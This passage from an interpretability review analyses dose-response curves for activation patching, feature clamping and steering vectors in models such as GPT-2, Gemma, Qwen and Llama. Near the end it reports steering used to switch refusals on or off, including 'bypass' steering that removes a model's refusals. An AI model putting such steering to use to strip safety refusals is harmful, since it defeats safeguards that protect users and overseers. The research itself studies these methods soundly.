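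The two percentages also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda multiplied the change in scale by the whole logit and compared the result with one head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the change in scale by one neuron's contribution and compared the result with the change in that contribution. The effect of a scale change of a few percent can therefore be large relative to the head's direct effect but negligible relative to the change in the neuron's contribution.

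Applying the gain to the whole margin gives a fairer comparison. On false statements, a full swap lowered Qwen's margin from 11.86 to 7.16 with a gain of 1.024. Without the gain, the margin would have fallen to 6.99, so rescaling prevented about 3% of the loss. The same calculation gives about 8% for Gemma on false statements, where the gain at a full swap was highest. Both figures are well below 30%, as expected if swaps shorten the stream less than deletions do, although the models and tasks also differ.

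The gains also help explain why Qwen's response flattens at large doses. On true statements, the first full swap lowered the margin by 5.26, but increasing the dose from three times a full swap to four times lowered it by only another 2.17. With the final scale held at its original value, that last increase would have lowered the margin by about 2.9. The growing length of the residual stream therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the flattening, and the rest must come from other parts of the network.

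## Activation plateaus, and features that are removed or doubled

A saturating response starts steep and flattens as the dose grows. When researchers move the whole residual stream from one value towards another, the output often changes little at first instead, then shifts rapidly over a short range of doses. They call the region of small effects an *activation plateau*. A slope measured there underestimates the effect of a full patch, as does a slope measured where an attention head is saturated.

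### Rotating activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus because the theory of superposition predicts them. In this theory, a network represents more features, such as concepts or properties of the text, than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature interferes slightly with the others. To compute reliably, the network would have to suppress this interference (*error correction*). A small change to an activation should then have little effect on the output.

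They tested this on GPT-2 small with 10-token passages of web text. They rotated the residual stream at the last token, after the first layer, towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The dose was the angle of rotation, and the response was the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. The divergence hardly changed until about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence began to rise immediately.

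A flat start is weak evidence by itself, because a KL divergence starts flat even if the logits respond linearly. Suppose two tokens start out equally likely, and the dose moves their logit difference along a straight line:

| Change in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.33 |

The first quarter of the dose produces only 9% of the final divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw the same effect in GPT-2 small. The divergence followed a step-shaped curve even when they changed the stream linearly just before its conversion to logits. Even if the divergence measure itself produces some of this shape, the comparison between real and artificial starting points still holds, because both curves use the same measure. Heimersheim cautioned, however, that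 the comparison might show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural inputs.

Giglemiani and colleagues preferred to measure the Euclidean distance between the final-layer activations of the original and altered runs. If those activations respond linearly, this distance is proportional to the dose, so the measure itself doesn't produce a flat start. When they moved real activations towards other real activations, the curve began as a straight line with a low slope. On average, the slope had changed by more than 10% of its initial value about 30% of the way to the target, and the curve was steepest at 52%. In this setting, the slope at zero dose usually predicts the effect of a quarter of a patch well, but not the effect of a half or full patch.

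### Stable regions between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, applied an ordinary partial patch to the residual stream at the last token, after the first layer. They tried 50 evenly spaced doses, from no patch to a full one, and measured the response as the distance between the final-layer activation in the patched run and the one in the unpatched run of the first prompt.

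In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet". The second ended in "was in", for which the model predicts "a". For this pair and two other dissimilar pairs, the curve was nearly flat at both ends, with a sharp jump between. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat ends as two *stable regions*, within which the output barely depends on the exact activation. The logit difference between the two top predictions followed the same pattern, so the plateaus don't come from using a distance as the measure. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

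They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books to compare OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The response was nearly linear in networks with random weights. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. The architecture has the same nonlinear parts before and after training, so the plateaus must depend on what the network learns.

A median curve can sharpen just because the jumps in different pairs move to the same dose. To check for this, Janiak and colleagues also measured the steepest slope of each pair's curve, and the median of these slopes rose too. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

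A plateau does not seem to end because one neuron crosses a threshold. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last MLP layer changed sign between two prompts, even though the path from one prompt to the other appeared to cross only one boundary between stable regions.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 large. They found that the curves grew flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with more layers between the patch and the measurement. They then froze the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLP layers at their average over the interpolation. Freezing attention had little effect, while freezing the MLP layers removed the plateaus completely.

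They also repeated the experiment on the GPT-2 large that Baroni and colleagues had trained to work without LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. This fits the earlier finding that gradient estimates for whole-stream patches did not improve without LayerNorm. If plateaus cause much of the error in those estimates, the MLP layers are a likelier source than LayerNorm.

### A linear range inside a plateau

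By Euclidean distance, a plateau is a roughly linear range with a low slope, and a logit difference can change in proportion to the dose inside it. The difference in measures therefore explains part of the apparent conflict between plateaus and the results for small pushes to GPT-2's residual stream, where the logit difference responded almost in proportion to the dose.

The distance between outputs also doesn't show the direction of a change. If a push of +1 raises a logit difference by 0.2 and a push of −1 lowers it by 0.2, the change in logit difference follows a straight line through zero. The distance rises for both pushes, so its curve has a minimum at the original activation regardless of how the network responds there.

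The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the logit differences for Janiak and colleagues' dissimilar prompts had plateaus too. The depth of the patch probably matters more. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested partial patches with only one block of GPT-2 small left to run, while in the plateau experiments, the patch usually came after the first layer, with nearly the whole network left to run. The prompts also differed. Two questions about capital cities call for the same kind of answer, so they are more like the similar pairs, whose response was nearly linear.

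The size of the change also matters. Adding a vector a tenth as long as the stream, at right angles to it, rotates the stream by about 6°, far short of the 40° at which the KL divergence began to change. A patch to a single head may therefore stay inside the linear range while a patch to the whole stream at an early layer goes beyond it. This would help explain why Nanda's gradient estimates were good for most single components but poor for the whole stream. However, the 40° figure is for random directions, and a patch moves the stream in a direction that carries information.

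### Which directions leave the plateau first

Heimersheim and Mendel found that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output at a smaller angle than rotating it towards a random one. They took this as a sign that the network is more sensitive along feature directions. Lee (2024) later called their baselines flawed because each direction was a target minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed some of the original activation. Heimersheim then added a note to the report he wrote with Mendel, saying that this might explain most of the difference.

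*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared candidate feature directions with mixtures of them. If error correction protects features and suppresses everything else, a mixture of two features should need a larger dose than either feature alone.

They again rotated the stream at constant length. For an activation *a* and a unit vector *d* at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

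a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · d

They rotated the stream at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short passages of web text. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest θ at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest response to the less responsive direction. The angle therefore marks roughly a half-maximal dose, like α₅₀ in the Hill equation, although its name suggests the end of the plateau.

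For two directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles, they repeated the measurement along mixtures, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ between 0° and 90°. They then fitted the breaking angles to a *superellipse*:

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the breaking angles for the pure directions. Dividing by sin θ₁ and sin θ₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so the exponent *p* measures only how they combine. At p = 2 the curve is an ellipse. As *p* grows, it bulges outwards towards a rectangle, where each direction has its own threshold and the other makes no difference.

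If both directions are equally sensitive, sin θ for an even mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for a pure direction. This factor is 1 at p = 2 and 1.12 at p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows.

At p = 2, the response model depends on a weighted sum of squares. If the weights for the two directions are w₁ and w₂, the weight for a mixture is

w₁ cos²φ + w₂ sin²φ

This is an average of w₁ and w₂, so a mixture can never be less sensitive than both of its parts. If the weights are equal, every mixture is as sensitive as the pure directions, and neither direction is privileged. At p = 4 with both weights equal to 1, the corresponding sum for an even mixture is only 0.5, so the network could respond to each feature and still suppress mixtures. Superposition makes the limit at p = 2 tighter, because a sum of squares has at most as many independent axes as the stream has dimensions, and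 there are supposed to be more features than dimensions.

In the model, the combined dose passes through an unspecified function, which could be a straight line or a sharp step, so the exponent doesn't describe the shape of a dose-response curve along one direction. A network can have a pronounced plateau in every direction and still have p = 2.

### Exponents near 2.3 and near 2

The candidate features included 33 concept directions, each the average difference between activations on two matched sets of prompts. Fourteen were for contrasts such as gender and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. The other candidates came from MELBO, which searches for the vectors with the largest downstream effect, and from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features.

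The controls were random directions, the principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most), and average differences between randomly paired activations. The random differences are the most demanding control, because they are constructed in the same way as the concept directions but without a shared concept.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column converts the median exponent into the extra dose, measured as sin θ, for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions.

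| Directions | Median p | Mean p | 95% interval for mean | Extra dose for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | −0.5% |

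The exponent clearly separates concepts from controls, but the difference in dose is small. A mixture of two concepts needs about 5% more rotation than either concept alone. For MELBO, the interval barely excludes 2.

The result for concept directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across all the models, layers, thresholds and measures that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. When they gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the median fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

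A quadratic response can also give *p* above 2 for an individual pair, even with no privileged directions. If two directions have partly opposite effects downstream, a mixture has less effect than either alone. Across many pairs, such interactions should raise *p* for some and lower it for others, leaving the median near 2. They can still raise the mean, because an interaction that raises *p* changes it more than an equally strong one that lowers it, so the medians are better evidence than the means.

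A useful check would be to repeat the sweep with one direction of each pair reversed. If the response is quadratic, the reversal would turn an exponent *p* above 2 into one below 2, whereas truly privileged directions should give *p* above 2 both times.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think 2.3 is probably too low, because their concept directions only approximate the network's real features. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8. The comparison is loose because the toy network has two layers and its neurons cube small inputs, so its response to small doses is flat by design.

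They also searched for the directions with the highest *p*, but found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high *p* is not enough to identify a feature. They add that plateaus could reflect a general robustness to noise, or a tendency to push unnatural activations back towards natural ones, instead of error correction for individual features.

### Basins, and a steering strength that adapts to them

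Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) measured the slope of the response directly in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and recorded the *speed*, which is how far the output of several later layers moved for each small step in angle. A *basin* is a range of angles with low speed between two peaks.

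On a circle through two real activations, each activation usually had its own basin, with a peak in speed between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996. This result agrees with the stable regions found by interpolation and applies to newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

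Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at only the first token of its response into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer.

If a steering vector has to land in a particular basin, the best strength should vary from one activation to another. An experiment tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The adaptive method measures the speed along the steering direction and chooses the strength that puts the activation at the deepest minimum beyond its own basin. The experiment compared this method with a single fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and with the best strength for each test token, found by looking at the output.

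The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or came from another language, over 10,000 tokens each from Wikipedia and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb | Other language, Wikipedia | Other language, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
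| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on both sets of text. The reduction in non-Chinese tokens was 19% on FineWeb, which is the figure in the paper's introduction, and about 6% on Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data.

The last row shows how much a better choice of strength could achieve. On FineWeb, the adaptive method closed 37% of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best strength for each token, and on Wikipedia it closed 9%. The position of the basin therefore helps in choosing the dose, but leaves most of the variation between tokens unexplained. The comparison includes no other rule for adjusting the strength to each token, so some of the gain might not require basins.

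### Removing a feature or doubling it

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that approximates an activation as a constant vector plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a number called the feature's activation. Training drives most of these numbers to zero. The feature's activation is a natural unit of dose. Multiplying it by 0 ablates the feature and multiplying it by 2 doubles it, so the two interventions move the residual stream by the same distance in opposite directions.

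Jack Lindsey tested the effects of removing and doubling features in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, multiplied each feature by 0 or 2 on inputs where it was active, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. As controls, he made other changes of matched size to the stream. Scaling the features affected the loss more than he would have expected by chance.

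According to Giglemiani and colleagues' summary of the note, ablating a feature did significantly more damage than doubling it. If the loss responded linearly, doubling a feature would lower the loss by as much as ablating it raised it. The loss is therefore nonlinear in the feature's size, but that nonlinearity does not necessarily come from how the network responds to the feature.

Suppose a feature adds 2.2 to the log-odds of the correct token, which has a probability of 0.9. Ablating the feature lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss (the negative log probability) by 0.59. Doubling it raises the probability to 0.99 and lowers the loss by 0.09. Ablation changes the loss more than six times as much as doubling does, even though the log-odds are linear in the feature's scale. Measuring both interventions in logit differences would show whether any asymmetry remains.

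Giglemiani and colleagues also write that turning features down changed the output distribution almost as much as ablating them. In that case, most of the effect comes before the feature is completely gone, which is closer to saturation than to a plateau. Lindsey's model had only one layer after the autoencoder, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus build up over many layers, so the two results are compatible.

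The size of the response per unit of feature activation also depends partly on the autoencoder. Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that feature directions from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer features at a time, had more influence on the output.

### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Doubling an inactive feature has no effect, because twice zero is zero. To switch the feature on, researchers *clamp* it, or set its activation to a chosen value. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and stated each dose as a multiple of the highest activation they had observed for the feature.

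| Feature | Dose | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The model mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Addition | 5 | The model gives 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Errors in code | 3 | The model predicts an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | The model predicts the output that faulty code would give without its bug |

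All of these doses lie outside the natural range. A clamp of 10 is ten times the largest value seen in real text, whereas doubling a weakly active feature may leave it well below its maximum. Negative doses never occur naturally, because the autoencoder's feature activations are never below zero.

These examples are good evidence that the features can control behaviour in the expected direction, but they don't show the shape of the response, because each row reports a single dose. Large doses could be needed because the clamp has to cross a plateau. The response could also be linear with a low slope, since one feature is normally a small part of an activation that combines up to about 300 of them. Measuring the logit difference at intermediate clamps would distinguish the two.

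### Predicting the effect of changing a feature

Researchers at Anthropic later tested whether they could predict the effects of changing a feature. They built a simplified copy of a language model out of features, traced how strongly each feature influences others on a given prompt, and then changed the corresponding features in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature when the first was ablated. The predictions therefore identify the strongest connections fairly well, although a rank correlation does not test whether the predicted sizes are correct.

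They also compared whole vectors of predicted and measured changes. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means an error of at least 0.36 whatever the prediction's length, so the predicted changes at that layer had roughly the right size, and most of the error was in their direction.

The errors compounded over further layers, and the predicted sizes could become badly wrong even where the predicted directions remained substantially correlated with the measured ones. The researchers suspect that normalisation causes this, because the simplified copy doesn't recompute the normalisation scale after a change.

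## Steering vectors turned up from zero to breakdown

The feature-clamping examples each report a single dose. To choose a steering strength, a researcher needs the whole dose-response curve, from doses with no noticeable effect to doses that turn the output into gibberish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived such curves for a simplified language model and compared them with measurements on eleven real models.

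### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model keeps only the last step of a transformer, in which a matrix W turns a vector *h* into logits. It has no normalisation and no layers between the steering and the logits, so adding αv to *h* moves every logit along an exact straight line. Training can choose the vector for each context freely. The proofs also assume that:

- The vocabulary divides into concepts of equal size that share no tokens.
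- Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability depends on the context only through whether their concepts match, and it is higher when they do.
- The trained model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

The steering vector is a difference of means between some contexts from the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. For each token *z*, let M(z) be its average log-probability over the first set minus its average over the second. The steered probability is then

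p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Under the assumptions, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The table applies the formula to four invented tokens.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, first | 2 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.325 | 0.644 | 0.848 |
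| Target, second | 1 | 0.090 | 0.271 | 0.396 | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Other, first | 0 | 0.400 | 0.443 | 0.238 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| Other, second | −1 | 0.500 | 0.204 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Whole target concept | – | 0.100 | 0.353 | 0.721 | 0.932 | 0.988 |

### Why the curves have these shapes

**Single tokens.** The slope of a token's probability is

p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M under the current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so M̄ rises steadily with the dose. A token gains probability while its M is above the average, peaks when the two are equal, and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M, so they peak earlier. Only the tokens with the highest M rise at every dose, and only those with the lowest M fall at every dose. In the table, M̄ starts at −0.39, which is why even a token with M = 0 gains at first.

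**The target concept.** Let F be the total probability of the concept's tokens. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, which is always positive for the target. If *r* is the starting log-odds and ν(α) is the total rise by dose α, then

F(α) = ½ + ½·tanh((r + ν(α))/2)

Any probability can be written in this tanh form, so the substance of the theorem is that ν always increases, and never faster than the highest M minus the lowest. If ν is a straight line, the curve is an exact sigmoid, as in the earlier log-odds example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that ν is straight. In the table, the concept's log-odds rise by 1.59, 1.56, 1.67 and 1.82 over successive units of dose, which is close to a straight line.

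If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability returns to the unsteered value at large doses according to the paper's text, but under the paper's formula it goes to zero.

**Cross-entropy.** Near zero dose, steering raises the model's average loss by

½α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The term proportional to α is missing because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero in every direction.

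Small doses therefore do less damage relative to their effect. For the context in the table, a dose of 0.5 raises the concept's log-odds by 0.81 and the loss by 0.066. A dose of 0.25 raises them by 0.41 and 0.016, which is about half the effect for a quarter of the damage. A real model is only close to its minimum, and may be far from it on unfamiliar text, so some of the change in loss, whether harmful or helpful, can be proportional to the dose.

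**Unlimited strength.** In the simplified model the loss keeps growing at large doses, eventually in a straight line. In a transformer it can't, because of normalisation. The steered logits are

W · Norm(h + αv + R(α))

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add to the stream. Those layers read a normalised stream, so their outputs stay within fixed limits however large α becomes. Eventually αv outgrows both *h* and R(α), and the final normalisation keeps only its direction. The logits approach W · Norm(v), which is the same for every prompt, and the loss levels off.

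### Tests on eleven models

The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and included others from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. The 12 concepts included joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Each steering vector was computed from 500 passages that Gemma 3 12B wrote to express the concept. In the main experiments, the computation also used 500 passages that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt.

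To test the prediction for single tokens, Taimeskhanov and colleagues followed the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. Choosing tokens this way leaves out those that had already faded by 200, so the plots don't show how common each pattern is across the vocabulary. The tokens that dominated at large doses had the most extreme values of M when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered a middle layer. So the rise and fall is more general than the explanation based on M. This isn't surprising, since logits can grow at different rates for many reasons, and those differences will produce the same pattern.

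For the concept curves, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the concept. Most curves looked sigmoidal, though the comparison was by eye, with no measure of fit. The exceptions had several causes:

- Steering an early layer gave erratic curves.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than easier ones such as joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
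- At some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the completions degenerated.
- When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise.

The standard judge prompt accepts any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that makes no sense. Most of the output on a high plateau can therefore be gibberish, so the concept curve alone can't show where steering stops being useful.

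Cross-entropy is a better guide to that. Measured on a million tokens of web text, it followed a U-shape around zero and levelled off at large doses in all the models, as the theory predicts. The plateau is good evidence for the argument from normalisation, but the U-shape doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt, then searching below it for the strongest concept effect within a fixed limit on extra loss.

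### Straight lines over a short range

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports straight-line responses instead of sigmoids. The experimenters steered 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the response passed the straight-line test described earlier (an R² of at least 0.90), so the study reports only its slope.

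The dose range explains much of the difference. The experimenters measured dose as a fraction of the stream's typical length and used seven values between −0.20 and 0.20. They kept to this range to preserve the models' general abilities. Within it, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. Taimeskhanov and colleagues increased the dose until the output no longer depended on the prompt.

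The responses were small as well. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.42 rating points per unit of dose, so the whole sweep moved its rating by about 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figure was about 1.05. A sigmoid is hard to tell from a straight line over such a short range.

The shape of the curve also depends on the readout. The study computed an expected rating, the probability-weighted average of the five possible ratings, which registers even a tiny shift in the logits. A judge looking for a concept in sampled text detects nothing until the relevant words become likely enough to appear, so the curve starts flat. The expected rating can't go outside 1 to 5, so it too must flatten if the dose keeps rising. Extending the questionnaire sweep until the ratings level off would test whether the two results are parts of the same curve.

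The filter wouldn't have excluded an S-shaped response in any case. On the study's seven doses, a straight line fitted to an exact sigmoid centred on zero has an R² of 0.97 if the sigmoid climbs from 5% to 95% of its range, and 0.91, which still passes, if it climbs from 0.7% to 99.3%.

The experimenters also used the filter to choose which layer to report. They steered every layer, discarded those whose responses failed the test, and reported the one with the steepest response among the rest. A result of 68 out of 70 therefore means that almost every combination had at least one layer with a fairly straight response. It doesn't show how a typical layer responds, and the test could have excluded a layer because its response saturated early. The share of all layers that passed would be more informative.

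The same study offers a check on the squared cost of steering, because its MMLU tests went up to doses of 0.40 in both directions. If the damage grew as the square of the dose, it would be the same on both sides of zero. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it was not:

| Size of dose | MMLU change, negative direction | MMLU change, positive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.95 | +0.60 |
| 0.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 |
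| 0.30 | −3.45 | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | −5.20 | −1.30 |

In the negative direction, accuracy falls nearly in proportion to steering strength. The theorem concerns cross-entropy on text the model has learned perfectly, so this result doesn't contradict it. But a researcher who halves the steering strength can't count on removing three-quarters of the damage to a particular ability.

### An average can hide a step

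A smooth average can come from responses that are all partly steered, or from a mixture of fully steered and unaffected ones. A calibration by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, illustrates the problem. They boosted single autoencoder features unrelated to the question, such as cooking terms during a question about organising closets. For each feature, they looked for the boost at which the model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92.

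An average score of 30 could mean that every answer scored about 30, or that a third of the answers stayed on topic and scored 90 while the rest derailed completely and scored 0. In the second case, the dose changes how often answers derail rather than how far each one drifts, and there may be no partly steered answers. A histogram of scores at each dose would easily distinguish the two cases, as would the standard deviation, which would be close to 0 in the first case and 42 in the second.

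Averaging over features causes a similar problem. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts a derailed answer with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and starts again while the steering is still on. It did this in 7.4% of responses when each feature had its own calibrated boost. When all features received the same boost, the rate peaked at 2.7%. McKenzie and colleagues explain that a shared boost is too strong for some features, causing gibberish, and too weak for others. Restarts happen only in a narrow range of doses, and averaging over features with different ranges gives a lower, broader peak. The height of that peak is uncertain because it comes from about six restarts in roughly 226 responses, the number collected at each of the ten boosts.

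A single response can contain two different reactions to the same dose. In one example, the model was asked to explain probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. Its first attempt, about standing, sitting and lying down, scored 0. It then restarted, and the second attempt scored 75, so an average over the whole response would not reflect either attempt.

The concept curves could hide steps in the same way as the persona curves described earlier. The judge marks each completion only yes or no, and both the theory and the basin experiments suggest that the effective dose varies with context.

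### Broken answers at the top of the curve

At high doses, some outputs are too damaged to score, and leaving them out can change the shape of the curve. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 personas based on real people and steered it towards gratitude or towards a lack of control. The model then rated its gratitude or sense of control from 1 to 7. At the highest dose, only 72% of the gratitude answers and 77% of the control answers could be parsed.

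The table gives the average of the parsed answers. The range beside it shows the lowest and highest possible averages over all 100 personas, calculated by counting every missing answer as a 1 and then as a 7.

| Strength | Gratitude: parsed | Average | Possible range | Control: parsed | Average | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 97 | 4.25 | 4.15–4.33 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 97 | 3.14 | 3.08–3.26 |
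| 2.5 | 100 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 93 | 2.92 | 2.79–3.21 |
| 3.2 | 97 | 5.72 | 5.58–5.76 | 91 | 2.86 | 2.69–3.23 |
| 3.9 | 72 | 6.19 | 4.74–6.42 | 77 | 2.39 | 2.07–3.45 |

Up to a strength of 3.2, the gratitude curve starts slowly and then steepens, and missing answers make little difference to it. At 3.9 they matter a great deal, because the parsed answers suggest that gratitude is still rising but levelling off, yet with the missing answers included it could have fallen. For example, if the 28 missing personas had stayed at the unsteered average of 3.85, the overall average would be 5.53, lower than at 3.2.

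For sense of control, most of the effect appears at the first dose, and the ranges after that overlap. The parsed answers fall steadily, but the missing answers could reverse that trend. The ranges are worst cases, and the true averages are probably closer to the reported ones. Still, the two curves have very different shapes in the same model at the same doses, and both are least certain at their upper ends.

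The model also broke down more often than the parsing rates show, because Fan retried failed answers. Each gratitude persona had up to two attempts. If the attempts failed independently, a final failure rate of 28% would mean that about 53% of single attempts failed.

Fan warns that results at the highest dose apply only to answers that remained parseable. This excludes damaged text, whereas the permissive judge in the concept experiments can count it as a success. Plotting the share of usable answers beside the average among them would separate the loss of usable answers from the change in those that remain.

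### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists call a drug more *potent* if it needs a smaller dose to produce a given effect, and they call the largest effect it can produce its *efficacy*. In the Hill equation, a lower α₅₀ means higher potency, and E_max is the efficacy.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argued that a common measure of steering fails to separate the two. Researchers usually tune a steering vector in ordinary chat and may then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task over several turns with tools. To check whether the vector still works, they can divide its effect in the agent by its effect in chat at the same dose. A ratio, or *gain*, above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering.

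In an invented example, a steering vector's effect in chat follows the Hill equation with *n* = 1, a maximum of 1 and a half-maximal dose of 10. One agent needs only half the dose for the same effect, and another has a maximum that is a third higher.

| Dose | Chat effect | Gain if the agent needs half the dose | Gain if the agent's maximum is a third higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.83 | 1.33 |
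| 10 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

A researcher who measures only at dose 10 gets the same gain for both agents. The choice of fix depends on which curve applies, because a lower dose would restore the original effect throughout the first agent's curve but not throughout the second's.

A single slope has the same weakness. With *n* = 1, the initial slope of the Hill curve is E_max/α₅₀, so it rises if the maximum effect increases or if the dose needed for half that effect decreases. In the moral-foundations study, the slope was 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.42 for the instruction-tuned version. Without knowing where each curve levels off, we can't tell whether tuning raised the maximum effect, lowered the half-maximum dose, or both.

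Pinto tested a range of doses in both settings, steering models towards refusing requests ("induce") or away from refusing them ("bypass"). In all five runs that allowed the comparison, the gain was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so whether steering appeared stronger or weaker in the agent depended on the dose. The gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10.05 to 0.84 for one Qwen2.5-7B run.

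A change in potency alone can't explain why the gain crosses 1. If the two curves have the same starting point, maximum and steepness, the gain approaches 1 at high doses without passing it. The curves must therefore differ in other ways too, and Pinto's test rejected a pure sideways shift in three of the five runs. Different starting points could account for some of the crossing, because a model that already refuses many requests has less room to refuse more.

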